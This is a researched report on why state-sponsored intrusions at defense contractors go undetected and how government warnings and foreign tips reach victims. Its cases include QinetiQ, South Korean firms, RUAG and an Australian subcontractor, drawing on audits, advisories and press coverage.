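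Intruders keep some back doors only as a reserve. UNC1549 installed programs that quietly contacted the group's servers for months, and used them only after the victim had tried to remove the group. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others as backups. After one victim had begun its investigation, they installed a version set to wait until a date months away before contacting its server. Someone watching the network for suspicious connections before that date would have found none from that machine and might have declared the intrusion over.

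Network monitoring can detect a back door only when it communicates, so it misses a dormant one. An analyst can find a dormant back door by scanning the files on the device, if the device allows such a scan and the analyst knows what the program looks like.

### Several intruders in one network

CISA concluded only during the response that several state groups had probably been inside the contractor's network, some of them for a long time. It did not specify which group had taken which step.

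Finding one intruder can make it harder to find another. Analysts who discover a back door search for its fingerprint, its command-and-control server and the accounts its operators used, and may close the case once all of these are gone. A second group uses different programs, servers and accounts, so the search may miss it. Investigations that are too narrow, like those at the British defense company QinetiQ, can also miss traces of a single intruder.

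At the unnamed contractor, somebody already had an administrator's account in January 2021, about seven weeks before intruders exploited the flaws in the email server. If the contractor had found the 17 web shells in March, deleted them and fixed the flaws, as most guides recommend, the administrator's password would still have worked.

When several groups are in the same network, a single dwell time for the whole case is also ambiguous, because it hides how long each group went undetected. If one group arrived in January and another in March, and an analyst noticed only the second in November, the second group's dwell time was eight months. The first group's dwell time kept increasing until someone recognized its traces as well.

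### Alerts that nobody pursues

Sometimes the sensor does raise an alert, but the analyst considers it minor. Mandiant warns that firms often give low priority to routine malware, such as a fake browser update, even though the group behind it may pass its access to a more dangerous group. The median time before such a handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Most of this evidence concerns criminals, who divide the work among themselves, so it is a weaker guide to state intruders, but it does show that an analyst can't judge how serious an intrusion is from its first alert.

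A warning sign may also reach the wrong department. To steal passwords, UNC1549 sometimes reset the password of a domain controller, a server that manages a Windows network's accounts. This usually disrupted the server and caused an outage. Employees would almost certainly notice the outage, but they would normally report it to IT support, whose job is to restore the service quickly. Unless somebody asks who changed the password, the security team may never hear about it.

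Intruders can also disable the software that produces alerts. In the 2021 case they shut down a program that was probably part of the contractor's security software, though CISA could not determine which one. Mandiant recommends setting an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly and regularly testing whether important machines are sending their records, since a sensor that has stopped working can look the same as a quiet network.

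CISA did not report whether the contractor's tools had raised any alerts before November 2021. The contractor may have lacked the right sensors, which would call for better equipment, or it may have had warnings that nobody pursued, which would call for more analysts. Other contractors therefore can't use the advisory to decide which to spend money on.

### How much the intruders' mistakes help

A long stay may also give the firm more chances to notice an intruder. Over a year, an intruder has to take hundreds of steps, and some of them will be careless. UNC1549 caused outages, and the groups at the contractor left 17 web shells on one server.

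Even BRICKSTORM is easy to recognize in some respects. A firewall or hypervisor should rarely contact the internet from its management address except to download updates and send crash reports, so almost any other connection is worth investigating. Yoder and colleagues know of several companies that found BRICKSTORM by searching their backups for characteristic patterns in its code. In several other cases the intruders had deleted the back door from the device, and investigators found it only in old backups.

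AI may make some intruders easier to detect. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, cites Google's finding that AI hacking tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. DiMolfetta reported the same day that an AI hacking tool had also turned up in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. But these traces help a firm only if it reacts before the tool has finished, and a spy who wants to stay for years can choose a slower method.

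Looking for intruders takes a lot of work. The checklist by Yoder and colleagues has ten steps, starting with a complete inventory of devices, including any that should have been switched off years ago. The other steps require records from firewalls, Windows servers, email and hypervisors. For key employees' mailboxes, analysts should go back a year, or as far as the records allow. Harmless events cause false alarms here too, such as when a VPN gateway logs in to a server to look up a user. The Russian groups attacked small contractors as well as large ones, and a small supplier is unlikely to have anyone who can do this work.

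An intruder's mistakes lead to detection only if the firm investigates the traces they leave. Suppose an intruder makes one noticeable mistake a month, and the firm investigates 5% of such traces thoroughly enough to find the cause. After 13 months, just over half of these intruders would still be inside (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51). If the firm investigated 30%, just under half would remain after two months (0.7^2 = 0.49), but this would take about six times as much analyst time, nearly all of it spent on false alarms.

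The known mistakes also come from intruders who were eventually caught, and others may have been more careful. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Stack he expected that many organizations actively searching for the BRICKSTORM group would find it had been in their networks for some time. If he is right, those networks already held traces of the group that the victims had no particular reason to look for.

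A tip from outside can give the firm a reason to search and make the search much less work. If the firm learns which machine or account to check, or roughly when the intrusion began, it can skip most of the checks. A list of known server addresses helps less against a careful group. For example, investigators have not seen the BRICKSTORM intruders use the same server domain against two victims.

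## Warnings from the firm's own government

When a government agency discovers a break-in at a contractor, it has to tell someone at the firm who can act on it. The most detailed public account of this process in the United States is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, released in redacted form in 2019. The auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials and heard from 14 organizations that had received warnings. FBI staff told them that many victims don't know about an intrusion until the FBI calls.

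### From a watched server to a phone call

A government warning often begins with a command-and-control server. An agency may watch traffic to it, copy its contents or seize it. The server's records can show which internet addresses have contacted it and when, and sometimes the stolen files are still on it. After a seizure, infected machines may keep contacting the server, which gives the agency a fresh list of victims. But if the intruders send the data through a relay, the agency may see the relay's address instead of the victim's.

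The agency then has to work out whose address it has found. Public registers show who holds each block of addresses. A large contractor may hold its own block, but a small supplier usually gets an address from its internet provider, so investigators have to ask the provider which customer was using it at the time. Stolen documents can identify the victim faster because they often have the owner's name on them, but names can also cause confusion. The auditors found a victim that had merged with another company between the intrusion and the warning, and the FBI had the old name in its case files and the new one in its list of notifications.

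Privacy protections can delay a warning when an intelligence agency discovers the break-in. These agencies hide, or "mask," the names of American people and organizations, as well as US internet addresses, so an FBI agent may have a report about a break-in without knowing whom to call. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found delays in warning victims whom other agencies had identified, in some cases because of the need to protect the victims' identities.

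Next, someone has to clear the information for release. The intelligence the FBI gets from other agencies is almost always classified as Secret or higher, and a supplier's network administrator may have no clearance. Agents therefore need a "tear-line", a less classified section that they can share. They told the auditors that a useful warning includes the affected internet addresses, the dates of the activity and something the victim can search for in its logs. The exact time matters because hundreds of office computers may share one public address, and only the firm's records can show which of them made the connection.

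CyWatch, the FBI's 24-hour watch center, rates the incident and sends it to a manager at headquarters, who decides whether to notify the victim. CyWatch then sends a request to the field office for the victim's area. For serious incidents, the agencies are supposed to hold a joint call, ideally within four hours, to agree on who contacts the victim and how. The auditors found that the agencies didn't always hold this call.

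Some requests to warn a victim contained so little detail that the agents who made the visit struggled to tell the victim anything useful. The FBI had created a special type of request to track victim warnings, but 29 of the 31 field agents the auditors interviewed didn't use it, and five had never heard of it. At least 61 warnings in the FBI's database were dated before the incidents they were about. The auditors concluded that the FBI could not determine whether it was warning every victim.

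Agents prefer to deliver a warning in person unless they already know the firm. One of the 14 organizations said the FBI had contacted the wrong person. A sales manager who gets an unexpected call from somebody claiming to be an FBI agent might reasonably take it for a scam, so contacting the wrong person can do more harm than the delay of a second call.

The firm then has to investigate, and by then it may be too late. One company received a thorough warning about an incident from nine months earlier, had trouble getting logs that old and had to bring in an outside security firm. The 180 days of logs that CISA asks for would not have gone back far enough. The FBI also can't make a firm act on a warning, and the firm doesn't have to cooperate at all without a subpoena or other legal order.

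Most of the 14 organizations thought highly of the FBI, but seven had received at least one warning that was too late or too vague to help them. The sample is small, and the auditors could not calculate how long warnings took on average because the dates in the database were too unreliable. The FBI accepted all twelve recommendations addressed to it, including those to set deadlines and minimum content for warnings, so the process may have improved since.

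### QinetiQ North America, 2007 to 2010

The US subsidiary of the British company QinetiQ received at least three government warnings in less than three years. The third came because intruders were still taking its data.

Riley and Elgin reconstructed the case for Bloomberg in *China Cyberspies Outwit U.S. Stealing Military Secrets* (2013). They interviewed more than a dozen people and used emails and reports from HBGary, a security company QinetiQ had hired. The hacker group Anonymous had stolen these documents and leaked them in 2011. Former HBGary executives confirmed that the documents were authentic, and so did Christopher Day, a former executive at Terremark, another security company on the case.

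In December 2007, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told QinetiQ's small security team that two people at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia, were losing confidential data from their laptops. Navy investigators had come across the data by chance while working on another case. The agent didn't say who the hackers were, although US intelligence had been tracking them since at least 2002. The agent also didn't mention that they were attacking other contractors, which was classified. QinetiQ didn't find out who the hackers were for another two years.

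QinetiQ hired Brian Dykstra, a forensics expert, and gave him four days. Dykstra said later that he had lacked the time and data to check whether the hackers had reached other employees, and that the company acted as if the two employees had "picked up some virus". He warned in his report that the company was probably not seeing the full extent of the intrusion.

On January 7, 2008, NASA warned QinetiQ that hackers had tried to break into the agency from one of QinetiQ's computers. This was strong evidence that the problem went beyond two laptops, but the company treated the attempt and the attacks of the following months as isolated incidents.

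Later in 2008, a team looking for security holes found that anyone in a parking lot in Waltham, Massachusetts, could get into QinetiQ's network over an unsecured Wi-Fi connection. The team also discovered that Russian hackers had been stealing secrets through a secretary's computer for more than two and a half years. None of the government warnings that Riley and Elgin describe concerned these hackers, whom QinetiQ found only because it had hired the team for another purpose.

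The Chinese group concentrated at first on the division in Waltham that made drones and robots. In 2009 it spent 251 days going through at least 151 of the division's computers, and sent the data out in small packets to avoid notice. According to an internal damage assessment, it took 20 gigabytes before anyone stopped it.

Mandiant worked on several break-ins at the division and recommended a second login step for remote access. QinetiQ didn't act on the advice, according to a person familiar with Mandiant's report. In March 2010 the intruders logged in remotely with a network administrator's stolen password and searched at least 14 servers in four days.

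In April, QinetiQ hired Terremark and HBGary. HBGary tried to install its detection software on more than 1,900 computers, but the software failed to load on at least a third of them and missed some machines that were known to be infected. The two companies also quarreled. HBGary complained that Terremark was withholding information, while Terremark suspected that the hackers knew about HBGary's search and were using its software to delete their own traces. By mid-June the investigators believed the network was clean.

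The FBI called in early September with evidence that QinetiQ was losing data again. The investigators found malicious software across the company's North American divisions within hours of their return. Some of it had been there since 2009, so it had survived at least eight months, including weeks of searching by two specialist companies. During this second search, employees deleted HBGary's software because it slowed their computers down, and the IT staff let them.

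Dwell time is a poor summary of the QinetiQ case. The intruders' known trail begins in late 2007 and the Navy noticed the theft that December, so they may at first have gone undetected for only weeks. But the FBI still saw data leaving in September 2010, 33 months after the first warning. In the fall of 2010, Terremark concluded that the group had targeted QinetiQ since 2007 and had operated in its networks continuously since at least 2009. That leaves open whether the intruders were there without a break in 2008, so the finding is narrower than the "three-year hack" in some headlines.

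Most of the harshest conclusions come from the hired investigators. Day said they found traces of the intruders in nearly every place they looked ("virtually no place" was clean), and they concluded privately that the spies had got everything they wanted. QinetiQ has not publicly accepted this. Its spokesperson told Riley and Elgin that the company doesn't discuss security measures, and it did not immediately reply when Schwartz (2013) requested comment for *China Tied To 3-Year Hack Of Defense Contractor*. A member of the board that oversaw the US business said only that "everything was duly reported". The best-documented loss is the 20 gigabytes in the damage assessment. Schwartz and The Register's *'Chinese' attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor* both mention terabytes, but in Riley and Elgin's article that figure refers to the whole campaign against defense contractors.

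William Ribich, who ran the Waltham division until November 2009, told Riley and Elgin that he had to weigh an uncertain risk against a growing bill for security products and consultants, and that at some point "you say 'let's move on'". The Navy's warning made moving on easier, because without the classified facts the problem looked like two infected laptops. If the agent had been allowed to explain that a known Chinese group was attacking the whole industry, QinetiQ might have given Dykstra more than four days. But the company also failed to follow up on NASA's warning and Mandiant's advice, so a better first warning might not have been enough.

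### The search of South Korean defense firms

South Korean investigators approached a group of firms instead of one. The main source is an April 2024 press release from the Korean National Police Agency, *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명*, about a joint inspection that uncovered North Korean attacks on defense firms. After comparing information with other agencies, the police attributed the attacks to three groups, Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky, based on internet addresses, malware and the way the hackers had set up their relays.

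From January 15 to February 16, 2024, the police inspected firms together with the defense procurement agency and the National Intelligence Service. According to the police, some victims had known nothing about the break-ins until the police contacted them. Others may have noticed something themselves, but the police don't give a number for either group.

The release describes three cases without naming the firms:

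- Lazarus broke into a contractor's internet-facing server from November 2022. The firm kept its internal network separate, but someone had left open a connection between the two for testing, and the hackers used it to reach the internal network. They copied data from six internal computers to a cloud server abroad.
- From about October 2022, Andariel used the account of an employee at a company that remotely maintained the servers of defense suppliers. Some employees there used the same password for private email and for work.
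- Between April and July 2023, Kimsuky exploited a flaw in a supplier's email server that let anyone download large attachments without logging in.

The inspection began about 14 months after Lazarus's first known access and about half a year after Kimsuky's thefts ended. The police or a partner agency must have noticed some of the activity earlier, so these intervals are not dwell times. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean defense industry* (2023), the Seoul police had already reported in December 2023 that Lazarus had stolen information about anti-aircraft systems from several defense-related companies. It is unclear whether any of those companies are among the victims in the 2024 release.

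The number of victims is also less certain than many accounts suggest. The release doesn't give a number. The Korea Times' *3 NK hacking groups execute concerted attack* (2024) cites police as saying hackers infiltrated about 10 firms over a year and a half. Jikguard's *North Korean Hackers Target Dozens of Defense Companies* (2024) attributes the often-repeated figure of 83 targeted firms to unnamed "local reports". Both figures could be right, since hackers can target a firm without getting in, but the evidence for 83 is much weaker.

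In the Lazarus case, the police analyzed both the victim's systems and the foreign cloud server to confirm what had been taken. The victim might not have been able to confirm this alone if its records had expired. Including the procurement agency probably helped too, because it deals with these firms regularly and should know whom to contact.

### Who warns US contractors today

The FBI can warn any American victim, whether or not the victim has enrolled in a program. In December 2017, its database contained 20,803 notifications, which covered all sectors and included some older cases. The FBI doesn't appear to publish a recent figure for defense contractors.

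The NSA works with contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. NSA (2024) counted more than 1,300 industry partners and 1,000 companies enrolled in the center's free security services. The NSA counts more than 100,000 companies in the US defense industry, so at most 1% were enrolled. Besides the filter for malicious addresses, enrolled companies can get a check of their internet-facing systems for flaws, an AI-run test of their internal network, and threat information that the NSA doesn't publish.

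Some of the center's warnings reach contractors before anyone has broken in. After tips from several companies, the NSA found hackers scanning contractors' systems for a known flaw and alerted the firms before there was any detectable break-in. It also found flaws that hackers were trying to exploit at several transport companies working for the US military. The companies fixed the flaws within hours and confirmed that nobody had got in. Because these warnings prevent intrusions, they don't show up in any dwell-time statistic.

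The NSA reports that its program blocked 3.4 million threats for a group of more than 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, but it doesn't say how many of these blocks led to the discovery of an intruder. A blocked connection may come from an infected machine or from an employee who clicked on a bad link.

The DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) sends its partner companies warnings by encrypted email and, in an emergency, by phone. It issued 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators of compromise in calendar year 2025, according to its *DC3 Annual Report 2025* (2025). DC3 doesn't publish a separate count of victim warnings, which tell a particular firm that an intruder has probably already got in. The closest figure may be the 132 "TIPPERs" that Kalka lists for fiscal year 2025. He doesn't define the term, but in intelligence work a tipper is usually a short, urgent report. Even if each one warned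 a different firm of an intruder, they would have reached about one contractor in 760.

DC3 also passes on outside researchers' reports of flaws in contractors' systems. Kalka counts 231 such reports in 2025, of which the firms had dealt with 128.

### The QTFY operation of August 2026

In August 2026 the US government disrupted the hacking platforms and botnets (networks of hijacked devices) of QTFY, a group that sells its services to the Chinese government and others (Kovacs, *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, 2026). QTFY used one botnet to hide where its attacks came from. On August 26 the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a US military cyber unit, published a joint warning about the group. Its targets included defense contractors, telecommunications companies, local governments and universities (gHale, *China-Linked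 Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that QTFY's tools let attackers enter highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years. The group started in 2018, so this is about as long as it has existed. The figure describes the whole campaign and can't serve as the dwell time at any one contractor. It is unclear from these accounts whether the government warned individual contractors before the public announcement.

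The victims included federal agencies. A government that doesn't notice an intruder in its own networks for years is poorly placed to warn a contractor about the same group, so the lack of a warning doesn't mean the contractor's network is clean.

### Why an agency may hold back

An agency that warns a firm risks alerting the intruder. If the firm resets passwords or disconnects machines, the intruder may guess that someone is watching its own server and move to a new one. The agency would then lose sight of any other victims connected to the old server. If the agency learned of the break-in from an informant or from secret access to the intruder's systems, a very specific warning could also expose that source.

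Suppose an agency is watching a server that collects data from 20 firms and can identify two of them a week. If it warns the first two after one week and the intruder then abandons the server, the other 18 get no warning. If it waits ten weeks, it can warn all 20, but the intruder will have had 200 firm-weeks of access. Warning early allows 20 firm-weeks of access, plus 18 for every further week that the other firms fail to notice the intruder. Waiting is therefore better if they would take more than ten further weeks to notice, which is quite plausible given the median dwell time of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases.

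But the first two firms lose nine more weeks of data for the benefit of the others, without being asked. If one of them has by far the most sensitive files, waiting may be the wrong choice even though it reduces the total. The calculation also assumes that the intruder notices the firms' response. An agency can try to keep the intruder from noticing by warning the firm quietly and asking it to leave the intruder alone for a while. The FBI often asks victims for permission to monitor the intruder on their systems, which gives the FBI intelligence and lets the victims make an informed decision.

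Secrecy makes it harder to coordinate warnings. In the FBI's most sensitive cases, staff outside the investigation who open a file may see only rows of Xs instead of text. The CyWatch staff who keep the list of warnings may then be unable to record which firm an agent has warned. Another agency that doesn't know about the first warning may call the same firm, and agents told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that this could scare off a victim that had agreed to monitoring or endanger secret surveillance. One agent avoided registering victims properly because the FBI would send registered victims a letter about their legal rights, and he feared the letter might lead them to withdraw their consent.

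US rules leave agencies some room to delay warning victims. The Justice Department's guidelines require investigators to notify crime victims unless doing so would interfere with an investigation. The FBI's cyber policy requires agents to consider a warning even when it may interfere. EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) describes the policy as saying that notification "should occur" in such cases, which is stronger than the auditors' wording. EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the procedures through a lawsuit, points to an Associated Press investigation that found the FBI had failed to warn US officials whose email accounts Russian hackers had compromised. The lapse shows that agents don't always follow the procedures, but it doesn't show that they withheld warnings to protect an operation.

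Agencies can also share secrets with a limited group of firms. In 2007 and 2008 the Pentagon gave about 30 defense companies classified briefings on the Chinese campaign, along with data to help them defend themselves. Riley and Elgin's source for this didn't know whether QinetiQ was one of the companies briefed.

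## Tips passed between intelligence services and national cyber agencies

A foreign government sometimes learns of an intrusion at a defense contractor before the contractor's own government does. State groups use the same malware, and often the same servers, against victims in many countries, so a service investigating a break-in at its own foreign ministry may find the internet address of an arms maker abroad. Because it has no authority there, it will usually tell its counterpart in the company's country rather than the company itself.

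Intelligence services pass tips to each other in secret, and their reports may name a particular victim. By custom, the receiving service needs the sender's permission before it passes a report on or reveals where it came from. National cyber agencies share tips separately, usually through computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the technical groups that help victims. CERTs mostly exchange indicators of compromise. They label their documents with colors that show how widely a recipient may share them, from red (nobody else) to white (anyone).

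### RUAG from the first trace to the public report

RUAG equips the Swiss army and belongs entirely to the federal government. In 2016 it had more than 8,500 employees at almost 80 sites, about half of them in Switzerland. Its computer systems were closely interconnected with the army's. After the break-in, the defense ministry expected to need until 2023 to separate them, according to GPK-N's *Standortbestimmung* (2018), a review by an oversight committee of the Swiss parliament.

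The intruders used malware from the Turla family, and SecurityWeek's *Attack on Swiss Defense Firm Linked to Turla Cyberspies* attributes the break-in to the Russia-linked group of the same name. GovCERT.ch, the Swiss government's technical response team, chose not to name a culprit, arguing that sufficient proof is nearly impossible to find.

The official dates come from GovCERT.ch's technical report and from the annual report of parliament's oversight committees, GPK (2017).

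| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | The oldest surviving logs already show contact with a command-and-control server |
| First eight months | The intruders spread through the network and send out little data |
| September to December 2015 | The intruders are at their most active |
| Early December 2015 | The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service gets a tip and contacts RUAG at once |
| Mid-January 2016 | Government specialists prove that RUAG has malware on its network |
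| January 25, 2016 | Federal prosecutors open a criminal case |
| March 23, 2016 | The government adopts 14 countermeasures in secret |
| May 4, 2016 | The press reports the break-in |
| May 23, 2016 | GovCERT.ch publishes its technical report |

The group had been inside RUAG's network for at least 14 months by the day of the tip, and possibly much longer, because it was already there when the logs began. RUAG had reinstalled many of the suspicious computers by the time investigators wanted to examine them, so nobody could establish how the group had got in. If the logs had covered only 90 days, the investigators would also have missed the whole quiet phase.

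The Swiss proved the break-in at RUAG in January 2016, at least 15 months after it began. Early news coverage made it look far more recent. Swissinfo's *Hackers target Swiss defence ministry* reported in May 2016 that hackers had targeted RUAG and the ministry that January, during the World Economic Forum in Davos.

### How the data left RUAG's network

The intruders spent most of the first eight months collecting passwords and working out which accounts could open which files. They used Mimikatz, a free tool that reads passwords and login tickets from a computer's memory. Eventually they obtained the "golden ticket", a key that lets an intruder create a valid login for any account in a Windows network. GovCERT.ch's published log of this step shows a copy of Mimikatz built on June 22, 2015, so the theft it records happened about nine months or more after the first trace, although the intruders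 may already have had an earlier copy of the key.

The attackers put two kinds of program on RUAG's computers. They used Tavdig, a simple scouting tool that was expendable if discovered, to judge whether a machine was worth their time. On the machines that interested them, they installed Carbon-DLL, which could pass orders and files between infected computers.

GovCERT.ch calls the infected computers that contacted the outside "communication drones" and the rest "worker drones". The exchange worked like this:

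1. A communication drone contacted a command-and-control server and collected a task, for example a script that lists a computer's network connections.
2. The task came with a list of the infected machines it had to pass through. Each machine removed one entry and forwarded the task to the next.
3. When the list was empty, the machine that held the task carried it out.
4. The results went back along the same path to the communication drone, which sent them out as an ordinary web request.

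GovCERT.ch never saw a task relayed through more than two machines. One relay was enough to hide a worker drone from anyone who watched only the internet connection, because the computer with the valuable files never contacted a suspicious address. Some infected computers could not reach the internet at all.

Inside the network, the machines communicated through named pipes, a standard Windows method for exchanging data between programs. The intruders usually named theirs "comnap", a name Windows had once used for connections to IBM mainframes. On the communication drones, the malware hid inside programs that normally go online, such as the web browser, so its traffic blended in with the user's own. This also got it past firewalls that allow or block connections based on the program making them.

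Most of the receiving servers were hacked websites whose owners knew nothing about it. Judging by the addresses, the owners included a hunting-horn school, a fireworks dealer and a funeral home.

The intruders sent about 23 GB out of RUAG this way, with peaks of nearly 1 GB in a day. At the peak rate, they could have sent all of it in 24 days. But they sent little on most days, and on many of those days the infected machines probably only sent a signal that they were still running.

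The total is only a rough guide to what RUAG lost. Those routine signals and some files the intruders sent more than once inflate it. But the intruders usually compressed the data, so the original files were larger, and GovCERT.ch may not have found every server. The Swiss government put the theft at just over 20 GB. In a statement reprinted in m-q.ch's *Findings*, it added that the data very probably included entries from the staff directory behind the federal administration's email program.

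Nobody can say exactly which files the intruders took, because the logs recorded how much data left but not what was in it. RUAG and the defense ministry assessed the incident differently, with RUAG arguing mainly from the volume of data and the ministry considering its importance decisive. GPK-N saw a confidential list of the affected folders, agreed with the ministry and rated the incident as serious.

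### Six weeks between the tip and the proof

The tip suggested only that RUAG's systems might be the target of an attack. The intelligence service contacted the company immediately, but the specialists needed about a month and a half to find the malware, even with information from both the service and RUAG. The specialists came from MELANI, a center that included GovCERT.ch and that the finance ministry and the intelligence service ran jointly, so the Swiss already had a way to get a secret tip to technicians.

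Neither parliamentary report explains the six weeks, but the malware's design was probably part of the reason. If the tip included the address of an outside server, investigators could use RUAG's logs to find a communication drone. To find the worker drones, they had to examine traffic between office computers, which many companies don't record. GovCERT.ch later advised companies to record this traffic and to block direct connections between employees' computers. Blocking them would have made it harder for one infected machine to relay data for another.

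The intruders were still very active in December 2015, so they may have taken some of the 23 GB after the tip, though GovCERT.ch doesn't say how much. Six weeks is short compared with the 14 months before the tip, and acting faster at this stage would have saved only part of the data.

Relations between RUAG and the ministry became difficult after the malware turned up. GPK-N concluded that RUAG's managers had probably underestimated the incident at first and had not always cooperated. RUAG replied that it had confidentiality agreements with other parties and needed a procedure before it could show their documents to the ministry. It also had few people with both the technical skills and the security clearance needed. The ministry said the technicians on both sides worked together well. But the government owned RUAG outright and still had this much trouble getting information from it, so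 governments can't count on quick answers from private companies.

### Watching the intruders until the press found out

The Swiss installed equipment to record the intruders' traffic instead of removing the group in January, partly because only a recording could show what it was taking. They monitored the group until May 2016, when newspapers reported the case. MELANI said the reports had made its monitoring useless, according to SecurityWeek.

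The parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence service learned of the break-in on January 28. On February 23 it urged the government to prepare quickly to inform the public, and in April it objected that the continued secrecy was hindering a systematic response. On April 20 the government lowered the classification of its countermeasures from secret to confidential, according to GPK. Newspapers published the details two weeks later.

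The Swiss watched the group for more than three months and learned about its methods, but they risked further theft. It is not public how much data the intruders took during this time, or whether the specialists kept the most sensitive files out of reach, so it isn't possible to judge from the outcome whether the observation was worth the risk.

The leak had one useful effect for other possible victims. According to MELANI's *Summary*, the government ordered a public technical report a week after the press reports so that other organizations could check their networks for similar infections. The report listed 12 file fingerprints and 15 web addresses. Until then, a company outside the circle of trusted partners might have had no way to search for these traces.

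### The dispute over indicators of compromise

After the case became public, Swiss politicians asked why RUAG had not found the malware itself. The government answered on June 10, 2016, that MELANI had for years shared technical indicators for this malware family with operators of critical infrastructure, including RUAG. It said companies were responsible for using this information in their own security systems. Six days later, RUAG denied failing to use the information. GPK-N recorded both positions without deciding between them.

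Both statements could be true. The list from the RUAG case includes three different fingerprints for each of three malware components, so a company that had received only one fingerprint for a component could have searched for it diligently and still missed the other two.

The servers were real websites that had been hacked, so GovCERT.ch warned that their domain names could turn up in most companies' logs. A match on the domain alone might mean only that an employee had visited the site to look up a funeral home. GovCERT.ch therefore advised searching for the full address of the hacked page.

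RUAG may have missed a good opportunity to detect the malware. GovCERT.ch had known about Tavdig since 2011 and Carbon-DLL since 2012, and it notes that the names of pipes and similar internal objects make this malware easier to detect. Whether RUAG had that opportunity depends on whether MELANI's earlier lists included such names and whether the company had tools that could search for them.

I don't think the government's answer is enough to show negligence. It establishes only that RUAG had received some indicators for the malware family, not that any of them matched the files and servers in its network. Settling the question would require knowing what MELANI sent, when it sent it, and what RUAG then searched for, and none of this is public.

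Unlike MELANI's indicators, the December 2015 tip was specifically about RUAG, and it gave specialists a reason to keep searching for six weeks.

### What is public about the tip's origin

GPK says the intelligence service "received a tip" (*erhielt der NDB einen Hinweis*) but doesn't name the sender. Swissinfo cites the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger, which quoted Alex Kuprecht as saying the tip came from a foreign intelligence service. Kuprecht was in a good position to know because he headed the parliamentary delegation that the defense minister had briefed in January.

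GovCERT.ch credits the discovery to "mutual sharing of information". According to its report, it passes the results of its analyses to partner organizations, which share their own results and report what they find in their networks. GovCERT.ch thanks partners throughout Europe but doesn't name the one that helped in this case.

These accounts are consistent if, for example, a partner agency found signs of the RUAG intrusion during its own investigation and its country's intelligence service passed them on. They may also describe separate contributions to the discovery. It is not public which country sent the tip, what its service had seen, or when, so a partner may have known about the intrusion for a day or for half a year before telling the Swiss.

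GovCERT.ch names 12 servers that sent tasks or received stolen data. Three of the addresses have Austrian domain endings, two have German ones, and China, Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have one each. A domain ending doesn't prove where a server is located, but the spread suggests that authorities in several countries could have examined part of the group's infrastructure without knowing about the break-in at RUAG.

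### An Australian engineering company in 2016

Less is publicly known about a broadly similar case in Australia. It became widely known in October 2017, when Mitchell Clarke, an incident response manager at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), described it at a conference in Sydney. The ASD is Australia's electronic intelligence agency and also helps victims of hacking. The hacked company was an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees that subcontracted on defense projects.

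According to Clarke, the intruder had access from at least mid-July 2016 and began copying data about two weeks later. The ASD learned of the intrusion in November 2016, a date also given in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2017 threat report. The dwell time was therefore three and a half to four and a half months. Clarke put it at three months, a period ASD staff had named "Alf's Mystery Happy Fun Time" after a character in an Australian soap opera.

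The intruder took about 30 GB of data, including restricted technical information on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport aircraft, a bomb guidance kit and some Australian naval vessels. The government stressed that none of the data was classified, but some was subject to US export controls.

Clarke said that a "partner organisation" alerted the ASD, but neither he nor the government publicly identified it. The phrase could mean a foreign intelligence service, another Australian agency or a private company. An outsider therefore noticed the intruder and told the ASD, but the tip may not have come from abroad. It is also uncertain whether the intruder worked for a state, since Christopher Pyne, then the minister for defense industry, said that it could have been a state or someone else.

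The company had little chance of finding the intruder itself. Its only IT employee had been in the job for nine months. The intruder got in through a flaw in the helpdesk website that had been publicly known for about a year, and the company also had internet-facing services that used default passwords such as "admin". RUAG was more than a hundred times larger and had a government agency sending it indicators, yet it also learned of its intruder from an outside party.

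The intruder at RUAG spent eight months preparing before taking much, so a tip in the spring of 2015 would have prevented most of the known theft. In Australia, the copying began after two weeks. To prevent it, a partner would have had to notice the first connections almost immediately and pass on a tip within days.

### What a partner must see and be willing to share

A foreign partner often notices a victim because the intruder uses a server in the partner's own country. Domestic law determines whether the partner may look at that server. The Swiss intelligence service's cyber unit, set up in 2014 under great time pressure, collected traffic records from Swiss servers that foreign attackers were using. The operators handed the data over voluntarily, and the staff believed that the operators' consent was enough. Oberholzer's (2022) inquiry for the defense ministry, *Vorkommnisse im Ressort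 Cyber des Nachrichtendienstes des Bundes*, found that the unit should have had approval from a court and the defense minister, and that it had acted unlawfully from 2015 to 2020.

The inquiry nevertheless recommended much simpler rules for such data. Analysts use it to work out where an attack comes from and whom it targets, and they need it quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. Slow approval also hurts other countries. If an intruder uses a Swiss server for three weeks and approval takes four, the Swiss may never learn which foreign companies the intruder was stealing from through that server.

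A partner's decision to share what it knows about a victim depends on trust. Swissinfo's *The Russia affair in the Swiss secret service* reports that two friendly intelligence services threatened to end cooperation with the Swiss if the head of the Swiss cyber unit stayed. Both suspected him of passing sensitive information to the Russian security company Kaspersky, and one said that classified information had reached Russian military intelligence through the company. The article is based on an investigation by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which had access to information from a secret internal report of 2021.

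The first warning dates from September 2018, but the Swiss service did not act until December 2020. The head of the unit then left. He said through a lawyer that the accusations were baseless and that he had not been accused of anything in the internal investigation. Kaspersky denied any improper ties to governments. The defense minister ordered a new inquiry when SRF published its findings, according to Bluewin's *DDPS launches administrative investigation into FIS-Russia contacts* (June 4, 2025).

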